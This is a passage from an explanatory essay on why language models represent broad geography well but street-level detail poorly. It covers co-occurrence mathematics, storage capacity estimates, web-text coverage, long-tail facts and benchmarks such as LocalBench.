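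People are only slightly more precise when they write to record or explain a location. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) found that "near" is by far the most common relation in collectors' notes about where they found a plant or animal, and that compass directions only sometimes come with a distance. For *HeGeL* (2023), 1,833 people wrote descriptions of places in Hebrew, about 33 per place. Some 44% of the descriptions included a compass direction, such as "South of Sharona". That is about 15 imprecise directions per place, and people wrote them only because researchers had asked for descriptions.

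In *CityGPT*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) also argue that web text lacks this kind of knowledge about cities, and they generate the missing text from a real map. A simulated resident travels through the city, and a program turns the shops, roads and junctions along the way into questions and answers. The map had no address for many places, so the researchers reconstructed the missing addresses from the road network. After training on this text, open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters matched or beat some leading commercial models on the team's own test of city knowledge.

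Next-token training can therefore produce a city-scale map from sentences as well as from routes. The poor results for real cities must have another cause, and the text is an obvious candidate. The text about the invented town had hundreds of exact statements about every point and, like the taxi rides, contained no shared names or outdated facts. The invented town's model also had nothing else to learn during the extra training, which damaged its general language ability. A model trained on the web has to learn a city's streets along with everything else in its training text.

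## Why broad geography is learned from text before fine detail

The evidence in ordinary web text is mostly which names and words appear near each other, and this is weaker than the evidence in the text about the invented town. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how a model can still learn a map from it. The explanation starts from the premise that text mentions places together more often when they are close. The same mathematics implies that broad geography is reflected much more strongly in the text than fine detail.

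### Scoring how often names appear together

Let $P_i$ be the probability that a word drawn from the training text is word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that two words drawn from the same short stretch of text are $i$ and $j$. If words were scattered at random, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from chance as

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

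Two town names score 0 if they appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never appear together. The scores for all pairs of words form a table called the co-occurrence matrix.

Word2Vec's training adjusts the words' vectors (their lists of numbers) so that multiplying two of them together, number by number, and adding up the results comes close to the pair's score. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found an exact solution for a close approximation of Word2Vec. The best vectors come from the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern $v$ that assigns one number to each word, and multiplying it by the matrix changes only its size:

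$$M^\star v = \lambda v.$$

A pattern with a larger eigenvalue $\lambda$ accounts for more of the matrix. Vectors with 200 numbers keep only the 200 patterns with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

### From distances to waves

The central assumption of the 2026 paper is a symmetry: the score of two places depends only on the distance between them,

$$M^\star_{ij} = C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j).$$

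Two towns 100 km apart would get the same score in Nigeria as in Norway. Differences in fame alone wouldn't change this, because the score already adjusts for how often each name appears.

Under this assumption the patterns are waves. Imagine towns spaced evenly along a ring road, and give the town at position $x$ the number $\cos(kx)$. Multiplying by the matrix replaces each town's number with a weighted sum over all the towns, and the two towns at distance $d$ on either side get equal weight. Together they contribute

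$$\cos(k(x+d)) + \cos(k(x-d)) = 2\cos(kd)\cos(kx),$$

which is the original wave times a constant. The same is true at every distance, so the whole sum is also the original wave times a constant, and that constant is $\lambda$. On a long wave, nearby towns have almost the same number and their contributions add up. On a short wave, some neighbours sit on crests and others in troughs, so they largely cancel. Long waves therefore have large eigenvalues.

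Karkada and colleagues work out the sizes for a score that falls exponentially with distance, as $e^{-d/\sigma}$. With half the length of the ring as the unit of distance, the variance of the wave that completes $n$ cycles around the ring is

$$a_n^2 = \frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2k_n^2}, \qquad k_n = \pi n.$$

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, so that the score falls by a factor of 2.7 for every quarter of the ring. The first wave then has a variance of $1/(1 + 2.47) = 0.288$ and the tenth $1/(1 + 246.7) = 0.0040$, or about 1/71 as much. On a ring road 5,000 km long:

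| Cycles around the ring | Wavelength | Variance compared with the first wave | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 km | 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 2,500 km | 1/3 | 17% |
| 3 | 1,667 km | 1/7 | 8% |
| 10 | 500 km | 1/71 | 0.8% |
| 70 | 71 km | 1/3,500 | 0.02% |

With any noise, two nearby towns look the same on the long waves, although in principle the longest wave alone could be enough to find a town. Its sine and cosine fix a position on the ring, just as a clock's hour hand gives the time to the minute if you can read its angle precisely enough. If Akure and Emure-Ekiti, 36 km apart, were both on this ring, the first ten waves would carry 93% of all the variance but only 14% of the squared difference between the two towns' vectors. The rest of the difference is in weaker waves, so a network that loses them still represents the region well but can hardly distinguish the two towns.

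### How a probe turns waves into coordinates

A linear probe can rebuild a coordinate by adding up waves with suitable weights:

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \frac{\sin 2\pi x}{2} + \frac{\sin 3\pi x}{3} - \dots\right).$$

This explains how Gurnee and Tegmark could read latitude and longitude from activations with such a simple formula. A few long waves give a rough coordinate, and each shorter wave makes it more precise.

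Karkada and colleagues prove that with the $r$ strongest waves in $D$ dimensions, the squared error of the best probe falls at least as fast as $r^{-1/D}$. At that rate, halving the squared error takes twice as many waves along a line and four times as many on a two-dimensional map. Halving the map error in kilometres takes sixteen times as many.

That rate is probably too pessimistic for a real region. The proof assumes a map whose opposite edges join, so the coordinate has to jump from one end of its scale to the other, which it doesn't do in a country. Smooth waves fit a jump badly, and most of the remaining error is close to it.

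The paper tests the rate on years, not places. The team fitted probes to Wikipedia word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, training on 60 of them at a time. As they added waves, the error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the other years rose sharply when the number of waves reached the number of training years, because the probe had begun to fit noise. A penalty on large weights, like the one Gurnee and Tegmark used, removed this peak.

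### How well real text fits

In English Wikipedia, the score of two months or two years depends mostly on the interval between them. Karkada and colleagues studied geography using the 48 contiguous American states. States aren't evenly spaced, so the formula for the ring doesn't apply. The team therefore built a matrix in which the score depended only on the distance between the states' centres, and computed its patterns numerically. The strongest patterns varied slowly across the map. Similar patterns appeared in Wikipedia word vectors, in EmbeddingGemma (a Google model that turns sentences into vectors) and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model.

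This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers compared coloured maps and chose the two parameters of their distance formula by eye. They also left out Gemma's strongest pattern because it reflected how many tokens a state's name has. The states are about 400 km across on average, so the comparison provides no evidence about towns.

Li, Sen and Hecht (2014) tested more directly whether closeness in text depends on distance. In *Leveraging Advances in Natural Language Processing to Better Understand Tobler’s First Law*, they used links, categories and article text to score how related pairs of places are in 20 language editions of Wikipedia. Pairs less than 50 km apart were on average in the 93rd percentile of relatedness, and pairs 1,000 km apart in the 70th. The distance at which relatedness stopped declining varied by edition, from 850 km in the Czech and Catalan editions to 2,300 km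 in the Japanese one. Western European editions had a second peak at around 5,000 km, which the researchers attribute to the many ties between Western Europe and the US East Coast.

The symmetry is therefore only approximate, and it is weakest over intercontinental distances, where language models locate places well. Something else, such as shared languages and country names, probably helps them there. The study can't show what happens inside a city, because it puts every pair of places less than 50 km apart in the same group.

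### Removing the direct evidence

One might expect the map to collapse if the text never mentioned two places together. Karkada and colleagues tried the equivalent with months. They set the score of every pair of months to zero, as though months appeared together only by chance, and recomputed the vectors from the rest of a matrix covering 25,000 words. With 1,000 numbers per word, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a verb.)

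The order survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears with "December" more often than with "August", which helps place December in the year. A matrix of just the 12 months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but a matrix of the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. Also, only 144 of the full matrix's 625 million entries were changed, so the changes barely affect patterns that thousands of words share.

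Karkada and colleagues write that a similar argument applies to geography. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. *Geospatial analysis of toponyms in geotagged social media posts* (2024) found that people use a place name less often the farther they are from the place, and that the decline follows a power law. If words for local crops, languages and weather follow a similar pattern, a network could learn roughly where Kano is without reading a sentence that names a neighbouring town.

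The same argument suggests why the map should be less accurate at street level. Thousands of words are more common in texts about northern Nigeria than in texts about the south, but very few, apart from the names of things on the street, are more common in texts about one street in Kano than in texts about another a kilometre away. A model would have to learn a street's position from direct mentions, which it could do without when learning the map of months.

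### Strong patterns first

So far the argument concerns the best possible vectors, not how training reaches them. In the 2025 paper, Karkada and colleagues also solved the course of training, and found that their model learns the patterns one after another, strongest first. The time a pattern takes to appear is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{s_0^2},$$

where $s_0^2$ is its small random variance at the start. If each wave on the ring starts at a millionth of the first wave's final variance, the tenth wave takes about 50 times as long to appear as the first. Stopping the training early therefore removes the weak waves, just as a short vector does.

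The weak patterns are also noisier. When the team trained Word2Vec on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the third-strongest pattern was geographical, with "adjacent", "located" and "road" among its closest words. The hundredth had no recognisable topic, and its closest words included "northern", "worker" and "oak".

Simple counting shows where much of this noise comes from. In a text of $N$ tokens, two names that appear $n_i$ and $n_j$ times will fall within 16 tokens of each other by chance about

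$$\frac{32\,n_in_j}{N}$$

times. Take Llama-2's two trillion tokens, and suppose that two countries are each named ten million times. The expected number is 1,600, and random variation changes it by only 2–3%, so even a modest effect of distance is measurable. For two shops named 100 times each, the expected number is 0.00000016. Even if being neighbours made them a million times as likely to appear together, most such pairs never would. Their score would be −2, the same as for two shops on different continents.

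The strict order of learning in Word2Vec may not carry over to large language models. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that in a simplified model of next-token training, a suitable weighting of the errors makes all the patterns grow at the same time. The 2025 Word2Vec paper likewise gets its clean steps only by giving every pair of words equal weight. So the theory gives firmer support to the claim that models end up knowing broad geography better than fine detail, and weaker support to the claim that they always learn it earlier.

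The advantage of broad patterns doesn't depend on waves, either. Suppose the text reveals nothing about distance, only which country and province each town is in. There are 200 countries, each with 10 provinces of 16 towns. Sharing a country adds 0.5 to a pair's score, and sharing a province adds another 0.5. A pattern that contrasts countries then has an eigenvalue of

$$0.5 \times 160 + 0.5 \times 16 = 88,$$

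while one that contrasts provinces within a country has only $0.5 \times 16 = 8$. The country patterns are 11 times as strong simply because each involves more towns. Patterns that separate towns within a province get nothing at all. Karkada and colleagues leave nested groups of this kind outside their theory, but towns clearly belong to them, and the activations probably contain a mixture of groups and waves.

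Both versions fit Barenholtz's finding that a second probe of Llama-2 recovered some of the order within countries that his whole-world probe had missed. We would expect this if the finer information were present but much weaker than the differences between countries.

### Inside a city

Karkada and colleagues make no claim about streets, so extending their account to cities is a conjecture. It could fail if people are hardly more likely to mention two places in a city together when the places are close. The network would then have no waves of any length to learn, rather than only weak ones.

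Many names in a city belong to more than one place. A method that gives "Walmart" or "Main Street" a single vector has to average over every location with that name. If a chain has 100 branches scattered at random, their waves mostly cancel, leaving about a tenth of the height of a single shop's wave. Language models can partly avoid this by using context. The verb "may" distorts the circle of months in Gemma 2 2B, but the distortion fades when the prompt makes clear that May is a month. A model could separate two branches of Walmart in the same way if its training text usually identifies the branch.

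A unique shop name doesn't necessarily help locate the shop within a city. Hu and Janowicz (2018), in *An empirical study on the names of points of interest*, examined 112,071 business names in seven American metropolitan areas. The names contain local words, such as "steel" in Pittsburgh, and they differ more between areas that are farther apart. But the most common local words are city names, which identify the city a business is in but not its location within that city. Restaurants, shops and beauty salons use local words less often than hotels do.

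Famous places distort the pattern in another way. In Wikipedia's timeline, the years of the two world wars form kinks in an otherwise smooth curve, because so many articles discuss the wars. Landmarks probably distort the pattern within a city similarly. Writers mention the Eiffel Tower with the Louvre because tourists visit both, but they seldom mention either with a nearby bakery.

Stars are a useful comparison because they also have exact positions, and people write about them for many reasons besides their position. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to a sphere and tested whether text mentions stars and constellations together when they are close in the sky. They found almost no relation in 17 million words of Wikipedia, where the correlation between the co-occurrence score and closeness in the sky was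 0.01. Only four of 24 astronomy books showed a clear relation, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.45. All four were observing guides, which are organised by position in the sky.

Storan and colleagues kept these four books because they passed the test, so the correlations are not typical of astronomy books. Together the books contain only 131,000 tokens, but they still produced a recognisable sky map, while 130 times as much general text showed no relation. Storan and colleagues estimate from simulations that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind, or 4 to 8 million tokens, would match the map in Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters, for the 39 objects they could count well.

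Most text about a city is more like the general text than like an observing guide. A list of the best pizza places groups them by quality, and a directory is arranged by trade or alphabet rather than location. The equivalent of an observing guide is a walking tour that names each building in turn. If the comparison holds, a modest number of such tours would teach a network more about a city's layout than a huge number of restaurant reviews.

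### Is there enough room in the parameters?

A network could also learn fine geography by storing each place as a separate fact, without any smooth pattern. Chu and colleagues suggest that their models did something like this with the Airbnb listings when coordinates were written as digits, which act as a unique label for each location. If a network can learn streets only as separate facts, the number of facts it can hold might limit how many streets it learns.

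For towns, the arithmetic rules this out. The Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometres, or 5.1 million squares of 10 by 10 km. Picking one of them takes

$$\log_2(5{,}100{,}000) \approx 22 \text{ bits},$$

so the positions of all 32,709 towns in GeoNames take about 0.7 million bits. Another 50 bits per town for the name would bring the total to about 2.4 million.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks on artificial facts and found that they could store at most about 2 bits per parameter. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random data, which has no patterns to learn, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter.

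At the lower figure, storing the towns and their names would take 1.2 million parameters, or 0.02% of Llama-2-7B, so a lack of storage can't explain why models so often fail to name the town at a coordinate.

Every shop on Earth is a different matter. Locating a place to within 10 metres takes about 42 bits, so 100 million points of interest take about 4 billion bits:

| | Bits for positions alone | Share of a 7-billion-parameter model at 2 bits each | At 3.6 bits each |
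|---|---|---|---|
| 32,709 towns, to 10 km | 0.7 million | 0.005% | 0.003% |
| 100 million points of interest, to 10 m | 4.2 billion | 30% | 17% |

If each point of interest needs another 100 bits for its name, type and address, together they would fill a 7-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter. They would take up less than 1% of a trillion-parameter model. Limited storage could therefore prevent a small model from knowing every shop, but it is a poor explanation for why large models don't.

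These estimates describe how much a network can store under good conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter requires each fact to appear about 1,000 times during training, far more often than a shop's address that is on only three web pages. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that capacity depends on the proportion of useful facts in the training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much more pessimistic estimate, that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

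A model also has limited space for facts. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama-2-7B can hold about 25 billion bits, which is about one-eightieth of a bit for each of the two trillion tokens it was trained on. It has to discard almost everything, and training favours whatever reduces the penalty most often. A fact that helps with "Nigeria" does so millions of times, while one about the town of Emure-Ekiti seldom helps, so training does little to store it even though it would take up almost no space.

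This may be why larger models learn the locations of more towns even though smaller ones have the capacity to store them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites a 2024 study in which models with 7 billion parameters learned facts from their training text more effectively than models with 1 billion. On that view, larger models do better at geography partly because they need fewer mentions of a town to learn where it is.

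## What the web says about places and what it leaves out

A larger model may need fewer mentions of a town to learn where it is, but it can't learn from pages that were never written. Models may do better on countries than on cities because the web is full of facts about countries, while much of what people know about their own city isn't online.

"Offline" covers several different situations, though, and a model could lack a fact about a city for any of these reasons:

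- Nobody wrote it down. Everyone on a street in Akure may know which corner floods after heavy rain, without a single page about it.
- Only maps, databases or images contain it. OpenStreetMap may show a footpath behind a gym in West Lafayette that no sentence on the web mentions.
- Few pages mention it. A primary school's address may appear in two old directories and nowhere else.
- Many pages mention the place, but not where it is in relation to other places. A pizza restaurant can have 2,000 reviews about the crust and none about the pharmacy next door.

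A map database isn't strictly offline, since anyone can download OpenStreetMap, but a model that learns from ordinary web pages will rarely come across its contents. The four causes predict different test results:

| Cause | Other questions about the same place | More web pages of the same kind | Access to a map database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote it down | Could go either way | No help | No help |
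| Only maps or images contain it | Mostly wrong | No help | Helps |
| Few pages mention it | Mostly wrong | Help | Helps, if the map has it |
| Many pages, but no relations | Mostly right | Little help | Helps |

GPT-6 Luna answered nearly every LimoBench question once it could query a map, but a map would help in any of the last three cases. To tell them apart, we need to know what the training text contains.

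### Addresses on the web

Common Crawl is a non-profit that copies billions of web pages and gives them away, and most collections of training text draw on it. In *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus*, Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues (2024) took 39,900 random documents from each of three releases, used Gemini 1.5 Flash to look for street addresses and coordinates, and checked its answers by hand. They estimate that 18.7% of documents contain at least one street address or set of coordinates.

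That would be about 580 million of the 3.1 billion documents in the 2024 release. Ilyankou and colleagues found only 139,126 files in the same release that were made up entirely of map data, or 0.004% of the total, and only 70 of those were in OpenStreetMap's own format.

The addresses of shops and schools are often online as text, but the layout of the streets around them mostly isn't. Coordinates usually appear in Google Maps links or in code that draws a map on the page, so developers who keep only a page's visible text discard the coordinates.

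580 million documents is a small number when divided among individual places. If each document gave the address of one point of interest, and the documents were spread evenly over 100 million points of interest, each place would have about six. The real distribution is very uneven, so a typical shop would have fewer.

### Which regions the text covers

Few developers publish their training text, so *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) looks for indirect signs of what that text covers. The researchers used the vocabulary of BERT, a Google model from 2018 that predicts missing words. A word gets its own entry in that vocabulary only if it was common in the training text. London and Paris have entries, but Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, doesn't. The researchers counted the entries for cities with more than 100,000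 inhabitants, then asked models which country each city is in.

| | North America | South America | Europe | Africa | Asia | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in BERT's vocabulary | 34% | 4.8% | 23% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 60% |
| BERT names the right country | 21% | 33% | 37% | 19% | 53% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 names the right country | 75% | 80% | 71% | 81% | 84% | 93% |

Decoupes and colleagues conclude that models like BERT are least accurate about the countries that their training text covers least. The figures for whole continents don't show this clearly. Asia has the smallest share of cities in BERT's vocabulary, but BERT scores best there. Many North American cities also share a name with a European one, such as Paris or Athens, which lowers North America's score for reasons unrelated to coverage. The pattern may be clearer for individual countries, where Godey and colleagues found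 a mild link.

The method doesn't work at all for newer models, whose vocabularies consist mainly of word fragments. The few city names in those vocabularies tend to be ordinary words too, like Bath.

When asked which country a large city is in, GPT-3.5 did better on African cities than on European ones, so uneven coverage no longer lowers accuracy much on that task. It seems to matter more at finer scales. In GPSBench, models named the right city about three times as often in North America as in Africa.

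Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap are also uneven, favouring urban, affluent and English-speaking regions, according to earlier research cited by Decoupes and colleagues. This limits one proposed remedy, generating training sentences from OpenStreetMap, because the map is least complete in the places where those sentences are most needed.

Text about a poorly covered country can also be less specific. In English-language tweets about an earthquake in Ecuador, about 85% of the references to a location named only the country. In tweets about American hurricanes, the figure was about 15%, and the rest included states and streets. People in Ecuador presumably wrote about their streets in Spanish, so the comparison is better evidence about English text than about everything online.

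### Facts that appear on few pages

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how many documents a model needs to learn a fact. For trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both the subject (Dante) and the answer (Florence). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

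When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents that mention both names, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. So BLOOM's 25% at ten such documents corresponds to roughly three useful ones.

Question difficulty doesn't explain why the models fail on rare facts. When people answered a similar set of questions with the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them, they did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

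The researchers then tested directly whether having more relevant documents made the model more accurate. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had had few, because the first model couldn't answer them either.

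Another of their results may matter more for places. When the two names in a question appear together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mention only one of them no longer predicts accuracy. By analogy, a thousand reviews that name a restaurant wouldn't teach a model which street it is on unless some of them also name the street.

Collecting more web text may not help much, because a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in others. The researchers counted documents for the same questions in five collections and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 among the counts.

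Larger models do learn more of these facts. But Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer them well. That is nearly 6,000 times the size of BLOOM, their largest model, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond their data. It is also probably too pessimistic, because current models train on far more text than BLOOM did.

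*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites later studies that agree with the main finding. A 2023 study found that models are unreliable on less popular facts but can answer when given a relevant page, and a 2025 study found that popular facts can crowd out less popular ones.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this crowding out can happen. The researchers trained small models from scratch and repeatedly tested them on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever country they had seen more often. France appears about 212 million times in the training text of OLMo-2, a fully open family of models, and Brazil about 67 million times, so a model that relies on frequency answers France. Next, the models favoured whichever country came first or last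 in the question. They learned to compare areas only after that, and only if the researchers had added enough example comparisons to the training text.

When Chan and colleagues evened out how often each country appeared, the early preference for common names weakened and the models learned to compare areas sooner. Under natural frequencies, the preference never disappeared completely, and late in training the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common name. This preference may be why GPT-4.1 answered Akure instead of Emure-Ekiti.

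Probably no country is as rare in web text as a shop or a primary school. China appears 441 million times in OLMo-2's training text and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Luxembourg is rare for a country, but it still has far more mentions than the 10,000 documents at which BLOOM was right more than half the time.

*Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), a test of what models know about time and place, found a similar effect for cities. It measures how surprising the sentence "I live in" followed by a city and its country is to a model. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 53.9% for pairs of fairly unsurprising places to 29.9% for pairs of the most surprising ones. The researchers think frequency in the training text matters more than whether a place is in the West. But surprise is only a rough measure of frequency, because an unusual spelling can also make a name surprising.

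### LocalBench: local facts that were online

A test built from web pages can show whether models know local facts once these are online. Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *LOCALBENCH*, wrote 14,782 questions about 526 American counties from three sources:

- 6,120 questions come from census tables and similar public statistics, such as a county's median household income or the share of its cropland that farmers fertilise.
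- 4,662 come from local news articles published in 2020 and 2021.
- 4,000 come from local forums on Reddit, with threads from January 2024 to March 2025.

The news and Reddit questions cover details such as which city programme in Broomfield, Colorado, was in its contract phase in March 2024. OpenAI's o3 wrote them from the source text, and a second model filtered out vague or subjective ones. GPT-4o mini judged whether answers to the non-numerical (or "narrative") questions were right, and it agreed with human judges 96% of the time on a sample of 200. Numerical answers counted as right if they were within 2% of the true value.

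| Model | Narrative | Numerical |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 56.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with web search | 35.6% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.3% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.9% | 3.1% |

The best scores were 56.8% on narrative questions and 15.5% on numerical ones, both with web search. Numerical answers had to be within 2% of the correct value, which is strict for most quantities. If the average journey to work takes 25 minutes, an answer has to be within 30 seconds. But one of the statistics is the median year in which homeowners moved in, and 2% of 2010 is about 40 years. If the same rule applies there, almost any sensible guess counts as correct, and even the low numerical scores may be slightly inflated.

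Gao and colleagues report that web search raised Gemini's narrative score by 13.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-4.1's by 11.4. The Gemini figure seems to be a mistake, because it compares Gemini 2.5 Flash without search to the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with search. Search raised Pro's own score by only 4.3 points. GPT-4.1's score did fall, but refusals can explain only part of the drop, since the share of questions it answered fell by 7.1 points. Its answers must also have become less accurate after it read the search results.

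All these answers were online when the researchers collected them, so the failures can't be due to information that exists only offline. But the answers may not have been in the training text. The test used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which can't have learned from threads posted in 2025. A model can also fail to learn facts that are easy to find. GeoNames is free to download, but the models in GPSBench could rarely complete one of its coordinates when given half of it.

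Models did poorly on LocalBench even with search, although the facts were on the web. The search either missed them or turned up something misleading. This also complicates the usual way of diagnosing missing knowledge, because a model can still fail after searching when the fact is online.

The researchers blame the design of current models more than gaps in their knowledge, because larger models did little better. Qwen3-235B scored about the same as the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. If the problem were that the facts are rare, the larger model should have done better. But many of the questions depend on a single article or thread, and even the largest of these models may fail to learn a fact that appears only once.

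A later audit by some of the same researchers also suggests that missing knowledge was a large part of the problem. In *Collective Narrative Grounding*, Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker (2026) sorted 1,000 wrong answers from LocalBench by type. Gaps in factual knowledge were the largest group, at 31.8%. Cultural misunderstandings made up 23.4%, geographic confusions 12.4% and outdated answers 9.1%.

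LocalBench tests local knowledge in general, and few of its questions are about where things are. A model could know every county's median income and still be unable to draw a map of any county. The LocalBench results support the idea that rare facts are hard to learn, but they don't show what a model would need in order to learn the layout of a town.

### Restaurants with thousands of reviews

Rarity should be less of a problem for restaurants, because people write about them often. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They sent nearly a million requests, each on behalf of an invented user with a stated age, sex, income and place of residence.

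On average, 31.1% of the restaurants the models named didn't match any real one in the neighbourhood. The rate was higher in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors and fewer Yelp reviews, as we would expect if models learn from what people write. It was also slightly higher in richer neighbourhoods after the researchers allowed for the other factors. They suggest that these areas may have more small restaurants that residents know well but that leave few traces online.

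Newer models made fewer of these mistakes. GPT-6 Luna's rate was 24.3%, compared with 35.2% for GPT-4o mini. Letting Luna search the web lowered its rate significantly in only two of the five cities.

Chen and colleagues treat the unmatched restaurants as inventions, but some may be real restaurants that have closed or that the model put in the wrong neighbourhood. An invented restaurant means the model lacks information about what is there, whereas reviews that omit spatial relations would lead it to misplace real restaurants it has learned about. Counting the unmatched names that exist elsewhere in the same city would show how often the model misplaces restaurants.

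The models never mentioned 94.2% of the real restaurants in a neighbourhood to any user. This is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems, because people who ask for a restaurant want a recommendation, not a full list, and a model may know a restaurant well but never recommend it. When the researchers gave the models 100 real restaurants and told them to choose ten, the models stopped inventing restaurants, but they still never chose 41.5% of the real ones for any of the 320 user profiles.

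### What people don't bother to write

People rarely state what everyone already knows and tend to report what is unusual, so text is a distorted record of the world. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described this problem, which researchers call reporting bias, in 2013. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe". A model that copied these frequencies would rank murder as more common than breathing.

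*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that speakers try to be efficient and assume that their listeners share much of their knowledge, so they leave ordinary facts unstated. In a city, this shared knowledge includes whatever is in plain view. Two neighbours who arrange to meet at the bakery don't tell each other that it is opposite the bank. A local newspaper that reports a fire at the bakery mentions the bank only if the fire spreads there.

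Reporting bias therefore leads to two of the four causes. People never write down some facts, and even when they often write about a place, they may never mention what is next to it.

People seldom write that a banana is yellow, and smaller language models were poor at naming the typical colours of objects. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested larger models such as GPT-3 and found that they partly overcame this reporting bias.

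But this result may not carry over to streets. Every text about bananas is about the same kind of thing, so a model can combine many indirect clues, such as recipes, paintings and comparisons with the Sun. Texts about other bakeries contain no clues to where one particular bakery is, so a model has to find its position in the small amount of text about that shop and its street.

Reporting bias also depends on the intended reader. People writing for strangers have to state what residents can see for themselves, which is why walking tours and directions to a wedding are full of landmarks. If this affects what models learn, they should know more about the layout of districts that receive many visitors than about that of residential districts with just as much text written about them.

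Language models can use spatial relations when people write them down. *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (2025) describes a version of Mistral 7B trained to turn written descriptions of a location into coordinates. The model combined several place names with the stated directions and distances, and it did better than GPT-5. Its errors were smaller for longer descriptions, which include more of these clues. The model was given each description, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would retain the location from training.

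### Can a model pass for a local?

Researchers can't easily test a model on facts that nobody has written down, because writing a test question puts the fact into text. The closest they have come is asking people who know a place to judge what a model writes about it.

Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker (2025), in *A Turing Test for "Localness"*, had 230 people chat with partners and decide whether each one was a local. The partners were residents, people from elsewhere or language models. Over 932 rounds, participants were good at recognising real locals, often by details such as a street's nickname, but worse at recognising people who weren't local.

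Participants usually judged the models to be non-local, citing vague descriptions of where things are, shallow expressions of feeling and a lack of personal memories. Only the vague descriptions have much to do with knowledge of the city. Someone who had memorised a perfect map of Atlanta but never been there would have no personal memories of it either. The vagueness could come from a lack of text about the city or from a tendency to write in general terms, and the participants had no way to tell which.

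The Atlanta part of *Collective Narrative Grounding* comes closer to testing unwritten knowledge. Gao and colleagues held workshops in which 24 people gathered around a large satellite image of their neighbourhood and told stories about it. One described walking home for almost an hour in muddy boots after a festival, along roads without proper sidewalks. The researchers drew 20 factual questions from the stories and put them to GPT-5. It answered 4 correctly, gave partial or vague answers to 12 and got 3 wrong. (These add up to 19, and the agreement they report between the two judges, 84.2%, also fits 16 out of 19.)

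The stories usually contained the missing facts, but the researchers don't report checking whether the web did too. GPT-5's typical mistakes were naming the wrong local official, confusing nearby places and giving outdated details of events. City websites list officials and festivals advertise their dates, so some of the missing facts were probably online. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to search the web for each fact and keep only the questions whose answers they couldn't find. The sample is also tiny.

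A larger study by two of the same researchers suggests that models have different problems with rural and urban places. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) used more than 12,000 questions drawn from census data, local news and social media. Models did better on urban areas than on rural ones when the questions came from news, but worse when they came from social media. The researchers describe rural places as suffering from a "poverty of data" and cities from a "poverty of precision", which they attribute to slang and complicated conversations, so more text about a city doesn't always give a model more exact knowledge of it.

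### Weighing the four causes

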